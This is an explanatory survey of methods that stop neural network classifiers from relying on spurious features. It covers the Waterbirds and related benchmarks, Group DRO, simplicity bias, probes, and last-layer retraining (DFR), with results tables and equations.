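# Reweighting and Removing Features to Stop Neural Networks Relying on Spurious Ones

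## Spurious features, groups and worst-group accuracy

A spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A core feature does determine the label, and continues to do so when conditions change. Training a neural network to classify images means adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels of the training examples, so the network can learn to use any feature that predicts those labels, whether core or spurious. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a case in which networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to particular hospitals.

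Several kinds of methods aim to stop networks from relying on spurious features. Some reweight the training examples or the features the network has already learned. Others remove the spurious feature from the network's internal activations or prevent the network from learning it.

### Waterbirds

Much of this work uses one artificial dataset. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds, which are all the other birds. The bird's appearance is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background.

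A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. The table gives each group's number of training examples and its test accuracy after ordinary training, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) measured in *Just Train Twice*.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
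| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |

Published descriptions differ on which size goes with which group. Kirichenko and colleagues list the sizes in an order that would make the 3,498 images waterbirds on water and the 56 landbirds on water. But in the original paper, Sagawa and colleagues state that the smallest group is 56 images of waterbirds on land. The other groups can be worked out from the 95/5 split, since 56 is 5% of 1,113 waterbirds and 184 is 5% of 3,682 landbirds. The tables in LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, and in *Mind the GAP* (2024) give the same assignment.

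A group is a majority group if the spurious feature agrees with the label, and a minority group if it disagrees. Group labels are annotations that identify each example's group.

### What the average hides

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta),$$

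where $\ell$ measures how badly the network does on input $x_i$ with label $y_i$. On Waterbirds, ERM gave Kirichenko and colleagues a mean test accuracy of 98.1%. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on, was 74.9%.

The four group accuracies in the table average 97.3% when weighted by each group's share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that set, so the mean would fall by less than one point if the network got all of them wrong. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on average, as Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, but its accuracy on both minority groups would be zero.

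The mean accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. The Waterbirds test set has as many birds of each type on land as on water, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's accuracy by its share of the skewed training set, and later papers do the same. A plain average over the test images, using the test group sizes listed in *Mind the GAP*, would put the same classifier at about 86%. The reported mean describes performance on data like the training data, where the spurious feature is useful. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a regression setting that relying on such a feature can lower the test loss on data of this kind. So a developer who selects models by average accuracy has no reason to reject those that rely on the background.

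Average accuracy also does not track the problem as training settings change. Using the same kind of network on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% from ERM under standard settings, 21.3% under a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7% when they stopped after one pass through the data. The corresponding average accuracies were 97.3%, 95.7% and 93.8%. Because ERM baselines can differ this much, the gains over ERM reported in different papers may not be comparable.

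### The other benchmarks

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to predict whether the person is blond, and gender is the spurious feature, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Women who are not blond are a minority group in the sense that they go against the correlation, but they are also the largest group, with 71,629 images.

The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", so the spurious feature is the presence of a negation word, and the three labels with and without negation make six groups. The task in CivilComments is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity. LaBonte and colleagues note that CivilComments comes in two versions. One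 has four groups, defined by the label and whether the comment mentions any listed identity. The other has sixteen overlapping groups, one for each pairing of eight identities with the two labels, so results on one version do not carry over to the other.

UrbanCars has two spurious features. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes the task as telling urban cars from country cars. Each composite image also contains a background and a second object that tend to match the class, and the object does so 95% of the time.

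*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, which sorts handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and colours each digit red or green. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random. According to the figures in *Fishr* (2021), a classifier that read digit shapes perfectly would therefore score 75%, while colour alone predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one training set, 80% in the other and 10% at test. The spurious feature is the better predictor during training, unlike in Waterbirds.

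The Bias in Bios dataset contains 397,340 online biographies, from which a classifier has to predict one of 28 occupations without relying on gender. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) measures a gender gap for each occupation instead of worst-group accuracy. The gap is the share of women in that occupation whom the classifier identifies correctly minus the same share for men.

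### Inside the network

For most of the methods, it helps to split the network into an encoder and a last layer. The encoder $e$ turns the input $x$ into a vector of activations $h = e(x)$, called the representation. The last layer is a linear map that computes one score per class, $Wh + b$, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, this reduces to a single weight vector $w$ and a scalar $b$, and the network predicts "waterbird" when $w \cdot h + b$ is positive and "landbird" when it is negative.

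A probe is another linear classifier on the same frozen representation, fitted to find out what the representation contains. For example, a researcher can fit a probe for the background on a network trained to classify birds. If the probe predicts the background accurately, the representation contains information about it, but the network's own last layer may still give that information no weight.

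The four groups can be drawn in two dimensions as the corners of a square. The horizontal axis is the core feature, with waterbirds at $+1$ and landbirds at $-1$, and the vertical axis is the background, with water at $+1$ and land at $-1$. Most examples are at the top right (waterbirds on water) or the bottom left (landbirds on land). The 56 waterbirds on land are at the bottom right, and the 184 landbirds on water are at the top left. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and the groups are overlapping clouds, but the geometry is the same.

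Suppose the last layer has weights $(1, 2)$, giving the background twice the weight of the bird. A waterbird on water scores $1 + 2 = 3$, so the network classifies it correctly. A waterbird on land scores $1 - 2 = -1$, so the network misclassifies it as a landbird. It also misclassifies landbirds on water, so only the two large groups are classified correctly.

There are two ways to repair this. One is to change the weights to, say, $(1, 0.5)$. The waterbird on land then scores $0.5$ and all four corners come out right, although no point has moved. The other is to leave the weights alone and move the points. If $u$ is a vector of length one along the background direction, then projecting $h$ off $u$ means computing

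$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u,$$

which subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $u$. In the drawing, every point drops onto the horizontal axis. Waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water land on the same spot, $(1, 0)$, and the weight of 2 on the background now multiplies zero. When several directions carry the feature, one subtracts the part of $h$ that lies in the whole subspace they span.

The example works neatly because the two axes are perpendicular. If the estimated background direction instead leaned towards the bird axis, say $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, projecting it out of the pure bird vector $(1, 0)$ would leave $(0.64, -0.48)$, which has length 0.8. Removing the background would then also remove a fifth of the distance between waterbirds and landbirds. Whether a network represents a feature, whether it uses that feature, and whether removing the feature also removes something the task needs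 are separate questions. In the drawing, they correspond respectively to the spread of the points along the vertical axis, the weight on that axis, and the tilt of $u$.

### Where one can intervene

Changing the weights of the training examples leads training to a different solution. The simplest version weights each example by the inverse of its group's share of the training data, so that every group contributes equally to the loss. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land.

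Retraining the last layer changes the weights on the features and leaves the encoder as it is. It can only work if the encoder has already learned the core feature despite simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to rely on whatever is easier to learn.

One can also estimate which directions in the representation carry the spurious feature and project them out. Another option is to intervene earlier, during training. Each training update makes a small change to the parameters in the direction that most reduces the loss on a batch of examples, and one can alter these updates so that they do not build up reliance on the spurious feature.

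Reweighting examples or features lowers the weight a network gives to a spurious feature, such as an image's background, but leaves the feature in the representation. A probe will still find it, and later training can raise its weight again. An advantage is that the network can still use the feature where it helps. Removal is supposed to make the feature unavailable to anything downstream, whatever weights are learned later.

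In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested both reweighting and removing the spurious feature on synthetic data with core and spurious features. Even with minority groups upweighted, worst-group error levelled off at around 55% for very large models, compared with 28.5% for the best smaller model. The large models memorised the minority examples and kept using the spurious feature for everything else. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise centred on zero, a large model did best.

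They could do that because they knew exactly which coordinates held the spurious feature. In natural data, the feature is rarely so easy to isolate. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies, and the gender gaps shrank but did not close, because other words still indicated gender. For their neural network, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.82 to 0.74.

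### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, is the usual yardstick for all of these methods. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average in ERM with the worst of the group averages:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the training examples in group $g$ alone. In practice the algorithm keeps one weight per group. At each step it raises the weight of groups with high loss, then updates the network with each example's loss scaled by the weight of its group. This costs less than 5% more time than ordinary training.

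The formula alone achieves little on a large network. A network that fits every training example perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so the worst group average and the overall average are both already at their minimum. Under standard settings on CelebA, ERM and Group DRO both ended at 41.1% worst-group accuracy. Group DRO pulled ahead once the researchers kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either through a much stronger penalty on large weights or by stopping early. After tuning each method, they obtained these worst-group accuracies, with Waterbirds means of 97.0% for ERM, 95.1% for upweighting and 93.5% for Group DRO:

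| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Upweighting small groups | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Fixed upweighting comes close to Group DRO on the image datasets but falls below ERM on MultiNLI. There it seems to have put too much weight on the rare group and too little on the others, whereas Group DRO adjusts its weights as the losses change.

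Liu and colleagues treat Group DRO as an oracle, an upper bound on what to expect from methods with less information. The bound isn't strict, because Group DRO minimises loss on the training set, which doesn't guarantee the best test accuracy. It needs a group label for every training example, so for a toxicity dataset, somebody has to mark every identity that each comment mentions. Group DRO can still help when the labels are imperfect. When Sagawa and colleagues gave it "wearing lipstick" in place of gender on CelebA, along with four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true groups and 37.8% for ERM. But choosing lipstick as a stand-in requires already suspecting that gender is the problem.

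## Features a network has learned and features it uses

Retraining only the last layer takes much less compute than retraining the whole network with Group DRO, but it depends on the encoder having learned the core feature. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that networks can rely on only the simplest feature. Kirichenko and colleagues found that such networks have often still learned the core feature.

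### Total reliance on the simplest feature

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's complexity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. If positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, a single threshold separates them. In a "k-slab" feature, the two classes alternate along the axis in k bands, so the boundary needs k − 1 pieces. A 5-slab feature therefore needs four thresholds, although it also predicts the label perfectly.

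One of the synthetic datasets in "The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" has 50 features, one linear and 49 of the 5-slab kind, and each predicts the label perfectly on its own. The paper's image dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Images in one class show a 0 and a car, and images in the other show a 1 and a truck.

The researchers randomise one feature at a time to find out which feature a trained network uses. They replace its value in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random, and leave the label and everything else unchanged. If accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance with two classes, the network depends entirely on that feature. If neither the accuracy nor the class scores change, the network ignores it.

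On the synthetic data, randomising the linear feature reduced performance to chance, while randomising all 49 slab features had no effect. Even with 249 complex features available, a network used only the linear one. The same networks could learn the slabs, and reached 100% using them once the researchers deleted the linear feature. On MNIST-CIFAR, four standard architectures used the digit and not the photograph, even though one of them reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

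The bias persisted even when it lowered accuracy. In another dataset, the linear feature predicted the label correctly for only 95% of examples, while every 7-slab feature did so for all of them. The networks relied on the linear feature alone and scored about 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they must have fitted many of the examples that the linear feature misclassifies, without learning the slabs. That looks like the memorisation of minority examples that Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues saw in very large models. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar preference on images of textures, where networks learned from a few coarse, low-frequency components even though the fine detail predicted the label better.

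Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights, trained on one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and $d-2$ noise inputs. The hidden layer's weights on the linear feature grow to roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times those on the slab feature, which barely move from their random starting values. In this setting the hidden layer learns almost nothing about the slab feature, so a new last layer could use only the information about it that the near-random weights pass on.

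Combining several independently trained networks did not make them use the complex features, and neither did adversarial training, which trains on deliberately perturbed inputs. The choice of optimiser does matter. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), stochastic gradient descent concentrates on the dominant feature, while the optimiser Muon learns several features at a more even pace. In a test with digits and a spurious pixel, Muon did better when the pixel was bright, but gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature.

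### What the representation still contains

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They then tested each network on ordinary composite images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, original test images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
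| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any minority examples. It misclassified most images in its worst group, yet it recognised birds on grey almost as well as a network trained only on those images. The network in the bottom row serves as a control because it could not have learned any link between backgrounds and labels. Its accuracy still fell 20 points when the images had backgrounds, so some of the errors on minority groups probably come from distraction rather than a learned correlation.

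The same effect appeared when the task was to name the background and the bird was the spurious feature. A network trained without minority examples had a worst-group accuracy of 36.1% on composite images and 92.7% on backgrounds alone. A network's score for a composite image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which fits the two-dimensional drawing of the groups.

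However, these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they had not learned about birds from Waterbirds alone. With a new last layer fitted on group-balanced data, an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 92.9% after training on it. A network that started from random weights reached only 53.9%. On CelebA, which has over thirty times as many training images, starting from random weights lowered accuracy much less, from 88.3% to 85.0%. Results on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence about what a network learns from spuriously correlated data, because most of the useful representation came from ImageNet.

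The Dominoes experiments avoid this problem because the networks start from random weights. The top half of each image shows the spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half shows the core feature, which is a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The two halves agree in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. After training, the researchers froze each network and fitted a probe for the core feature on its representation, using data in which all four groups were the same size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe can score well by detecting something that only correlates with its target. But in balanced data the top digit gives no information about the label, so the probe cannot succeed by reading it.

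With 100% agreement, all the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, as the work of Shah and colleagues would predict. Yet the probe recovered the core feature with high accuracy for the 7s and 9s and for the clothes, and did poorly only on cars and trucks. With 99% or 95% agreement, it came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three datasets.

A further baseline weakens the result for perfect correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone, so the networks never needed the core feature, and then fitted a new last layer to classify the bottom halves. These networks reached 92.5% on the 7s and 9s, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on cars and trucks. Networks trained on full images at 100% agreement did about as well on clothes and vehicles. Features for telling 0 from 1 apparently also help to tell a coat from a dress, so decoding the clothes does not prove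 that the network learned anything about clothes. Only the 7s and 9s showed a clear gain over the baseline (99% against 92%).

### Why the two findings are compatible

The randomisation test measures which features the output depends on, so it can miss a feature that a probe would find in the representation. Suppose the last layer gives the core feature a weight of 0 and the spurious feature a weight of 1. Randomising the core feature then doesn't change the output, so the network appears to ignore it, but a probe can still recover it perfectly. Shah and colleagues tested only outputs, and in their image experiments the simple feature always agreed with the label.

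When the top digit matches the label in every training image, the network has no reason to learn anything else. At 99% agreement, the digit and label disagree in one image in a hundred, and the network can reduce its loss on those images only by learning the core feature or by memorising them. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a probe can recover the core feature if the correlation is weaker than 100% or if the gap in difficulty is smaller than that between digits and photographs. The probe fails when the correlation is perfect and the gap is large, as with the cars and trucks.

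This is a rule of thumb from a few small datasets. The 7-slab experiment could be an exception, since its simple feature was only 95% accurate and the networks still did not use the more accurate ones. It is hard to tell without a probe of those networks.

When a feature can't be decoded from a network's final representation, earlier layers may still hold some information about it. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) probed successive layers of a network trained on paired digits and photographs. The photograph's class could be partly decoded from the early layers, but the later layers suppressed it. On similar images, *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found signs that training can also erase useful random features the network started with.

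### Where in the network the damage occurs

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, estimated how much of the damage a new last layer could repair. They divided each of four image architectures into six blocks, the sixth being the last layer. They trained the blocks at the same time, some on data with a strong spurious correlation and others on clean data, in which the spurious feature carried no information about the label. They then compared error rates on clean test images.

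One network on Waterbirds had an error rate of 18.2% when every block learned from the skewed data and 2.1% when every block learned from clean data. Giving only the last layer clean data cut the error rate to roughly 7%, closing about two thirds of the gap. Across the architectures and datasets, when the correlation was strongest, training only the last layer on clean data closed between 67% and 88% of the gap. Most of the remaining gap came from the block just before the last layer. These networks started from ImageNet weights, so the figures may be too optimistic for networks trained from scratch.

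The opposite repair, training the encoder on clean Waterbirds data and only the last layer on the skewed data, also removed nearly the whole gap. The last layer evidently relies on the background only when the encoder has already made it prominent. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that no single block is responsible, and that early blocks mainly encode the spurious feature while later ones lose the core feature. Where the spurious feature is encoded depends on the dataset. Digits stamped on the images as watermarks entered the representation in early or middle blocks, but on CelebA around 60% of the encoding of gender happened in the block just before the last layer.

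### When more data changes the feature a network uses

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has to include the model itself and the corrections for whatever the model predicts badly. With $N$ training examples, the learner should choose the model $p$ that minimises

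$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $D(p)$ is the average number of excess bits per label due to its imperfect predictions. A model based on a simple spurious feature has a small $L$ and a larger $D$. Setting the two totals equal gives the amount of data at which the core feature becomes the cheaper choice:

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{spurious}}}{D_{\text{spurious}} - D_{\text{core}}}.$$

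Suppose the core model takes 900 more bits to describe than the spurious model but saves 0.45 bits per example. The switch to the core model then comes at 2,000 examples. If the spurious feature predicts the training labels as well as the core feature does, as in MNIST-CIFAR, the saving per example is zero and no amount of data will cause a switch.

To estimate $L$, the researchers trained networks on growing amounts of data and added up the extra loss before performance levelled off. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples. They tested the theory on coloured digits, varying how reliable and how complex the features were. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

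More data did not always help, because some images also carried small watermarks that revealed which environment, or data source, they came from, and therefore how to interpret their colour. The watermarks were very predictive but took many examples to learn, so reliance on digit shape rose with the size of the training set, peaked, and then fell as the networks learned them. The theory assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of features and that the learner switches abruptly between models, but the networks switched gradually. Estimating the quantities in the theory also requires data in which all the other features can be shuffled, which is rarely possible outside a benchmark.

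### Decodable features that the network does not use

Walker, Humayun and colleagues prove in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) that a ReLU network can treat two kinds of input as distinct features only if they are linearly separable at some layer. Separability is not enough, because a later layer can map both kinds to the same output. The researchers also coloured pictures of clothing and varied how closely colour correlated with the label. Probes could recover the colour from the activations even when it was random and therefore useless for the task.

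Even when a network uses a feature, a probe for that feature may point in the wrong direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They split the model's activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation vector using only a few features. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Deleting these shared features changed up to 27% of answers, against 6% for features that only the probe relied on. The gap was narrower (12.2% against 8.5%) when the researchers selected the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other.

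Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace part of the problem to how researchers fit probes. Along each principal direction of the activations, a least-squares probe has the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where cov is the covariance between the target and the activations along that direction, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of those activations, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, a direction with almost no variance can get an enormous weight from a tiny chance covariance. The penalty keeps the denominator from approaching zero.

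They tested this on birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B. They copied one person's activation along the probe's direction into another person's and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. The unpenalised probe read birth years more accurately than the penalised one, but copying along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Copying along the penalised probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 that the researchers got by optimising a direction directly for the intervention. Projecting out an unpenalised probe's direction could therefore leave a model's behaviour almost unchanged, even if the probe reads the feature accurately.

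## Reweighting learned features by retraining the last layer

If a network has learned the core feature but gives the spurious one too much weight, replacing its last layer may be enough to correct the weighting. Kirichenko and colleagues call this Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). The new last layer is the kind of probe that recovered the core feature in their experiments.

### The procedure

DFR needs a small held-out dataset with group labels. In the main experiments this is the validation set that comes with each benchmark.

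1. Train the network by ERM on the full training set, without group labels or reweighting.
2. Discard the last layer and use the frozen encoder to compute the representation of every held-out example. Rescale each coordinate to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
3. Draw a group-balanced subset by keeping all of the smallest held-out group and an equally large random sample of each other group.
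4. Fit a logistic regression to that subset with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which is a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets, and average the ten sets of weights.

With two classes coded as $y = \pm 1$, step 4 minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot h_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|,$$

where $h_i$ is the representation of example $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a balanced subset, the background carries no information about the bird, so putting weight on it does not reduce the loss. The only setting to tune is $\lambda$. Kirichenko and colleagues fit on half of the held-out data, choose the value with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refit on all of it.

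The penalty matters because there are so few examples. The smallest held-out group in Waterbirds has 133 images, so a balanced subset has only 532, while the representation has 2,048 coordinates. A linear classifier can therefore fit the labels perfectly in many ways, some of which rely on coincidences. The $\ell_1$ penalty grows at the same rate however small a weight is, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the Waterbirds experiment in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that DFR set 65% of the last layer's weights to zero. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

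Averaging compensates for the data each subset leaves out. On CelebA, a balanced subset contains 728 of the 19,867 validation images. A single fit reached about 85%, and an average of three reached 88.6%.

One could instead keep all the held-out data and sample the rare groups more often. This gave only 67.7% on CelebA, but the researchers also optimised the last layer differently, so sampling may not explain the whole gap.

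### Why the last layer needs new data

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether the balanced subset could come from the training set. The table gives worst-group accuracies for three versions of DFR.

| Encoder trained on | Last layer fitted on | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | Balanced training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
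| Training set without minority groups | Balanced training data | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Full training set | Balanced validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The encoder in the second row was trained without the minority groups, yet the resulting classifier beat the one in the first row on three of the four datasets. With its original last layer, the second-row network had a worst-group accuracy of 8.4% on CivilComments.

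The likely reason is that an encoder fits the minority examples it trains on, so it represents them differently from new examples of the same group. A plot of the Waterbirds representations showed such a shift. A last layer fitted to the training examples is then tested on minority examples whose representations differ from those it was fitted to. If the last layer is instead fitted to examples the encoder has not trained on, their representations should resemble those of the test examples.

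### Results on the benchmarks

Each cell below gives the worst-group accuracy followed by the mean accuracy, weighted by the groups' shares of the training set.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 92.9% / 94.2% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

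DFR roughly matches Group DRO except on MultiNLI, where it is three points behind, and it doesn't use group labels for the training set. Both methods lose some mean accuracy, as one would expect, because relying on the spurious feature raises it.

The comparison on Waterbirds favors DFR, because Group DRO uses the validation set only for tuning, while DFR also fits weights on it. The validation set has more than twice as many minority examples as the training set, with 133 waterbirds on land and 466 landbirds on water, against 56 and 184. The versions of DFR that fit only on training data reached about 90%, slightly below Group DRO.

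DFR is less sensitive than ERM to how the original network was trained. Across eight training configurations on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, and DFR's from 88.0% to 93.1%.

Retraining more of the network on the same balanced data did not help. Retraining the last two layers made no difference on Waterbirds and lowered accuracy by about a point on CelebA. Retraining every layer from scratch reached only 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA, presumably because a few hundred images are not enough to learn a good encoder.

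### Where the improvement comes from

LaBonte and colleagues had reported that last-layer retraining could help even when the held-out set was as imbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

Their first hypothesis was based on neural collapse, in which long training draws all the training examples of a class towards a single point in the representation. The majority group would largely determine that point's position, which would bias the last layer. Held-out examples would not have collapsed. Gradient descent on them would also move a new last layer towards the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. This classifier might rely less on the spurious feature.

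The experiments supported neither part. Under neural collapse, the ratio of variation within classes to variation between classes would approach zero. On all four benchmarks, this ratio levelled off after the first few epochs and was still not close to zero after more than three times the usual training. The last layer was still far from the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin also predicted its accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

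Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they trained the ERM baseline on both sets together. Retraining gave a significant improvement only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the accuracy of retrained networks had a correlation above 0.9 with that of ERM networks trained at the same ratio. The correlation was weaker on CelebA and MultiNLI.

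This suggests more ordinary explanations for the earlier result. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues retrained on half of the validation set, in which each type of bird appears equally often on land and water. On CelebA and CivilComments, they trained the original network by sampling the smaller class more often. This can lower worst-group accuracy on these datasets, which leaves more room for improvement.

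Retraining the last layer is therefore best seen as a way to apply balanced data with little compute, because restricting training to one layer does not itself remove bias. It is still useful in practice, since a new last layer could match the best class-balanced ERM network even when its encoder came from a run in which class balancing had worked poorly. However, equal groups are not always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio of group sizes approached 1.

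### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Kirichenko and colleagues also applied DFR to a standard network trained on ImageNet. For the background test, they used images of objects from nine broad classes, each pasted onto a randomly chosen background. A baseline last layer, fitted to the ordinary images, was 92% accurate on objects against black backgrounds but 86% accurate against random ones.

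They then replaced the background of each test image with seven alternatives, including paintings and plain colours. The baseline's prediction stayed the same in 87.5% of cases. Fitting the last layer to the images with random backgrounds raised this to 92.4%, and using a mixture of those and ordinary images raised it to 93.1%. The mixture also kept most of the accuracy on ordinary images, where the background is a useful clue.

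The texture test uses images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of these images that a network classifies by shape. To raise shape bias, the researchers retrained the last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which style transfer has removed the original textures.

| What was trained | Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
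|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| New last layer on that network | Stylized | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| New last layer on that network | ImageNet and Stylized | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network | ImageNet and Stylized | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Whole network | Stylized | 81.4% | 60.3% |

Training a new last layer on both kinds of images worked nearly as well as training the full network, and took minutes on a single GPU. With stylised images alone, full training reached a shape bias of 81.4%, while training a new last layer reached only 34.0%. The ImageNet encoder evidently does not represent shape in a form that lets a linear classifier ignore texture.

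DFR's worst-group accuracy also fell on coloured digits as the correlation between colour and label grew stronger. It was 93.8% at a correlation of 80%, 91.6% at 95%, and 77.3% when colour matched the label in every training image. A network trained without any correlation reached 94.5%. ERM scored zero when the correlation was perfect, so retraining the last layer recovered much but not all of the lost accuracy.

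### Neurons that respond to both features

Le and colleagues tested DFR on classifying photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones do. The researchers added patches to some malignant images in the validation and test sets to create the missing group of malignant images with patches.

| Group | ERM | DFR |
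|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

They report that accuracy improved from 64.4% to 85.8% on the group that was worst under ERM. But after DFR the worst group is benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy by the usual definition rose only to 77.7%.

These figures are also weak evidence about reliance on patches. If the ERM network relied on patches to classify lesions as benign, it should have been much less accurate on malignant lesions with patches than on those without, but the two accuracies are almost identical. The added patches may not look enough like the real ones.

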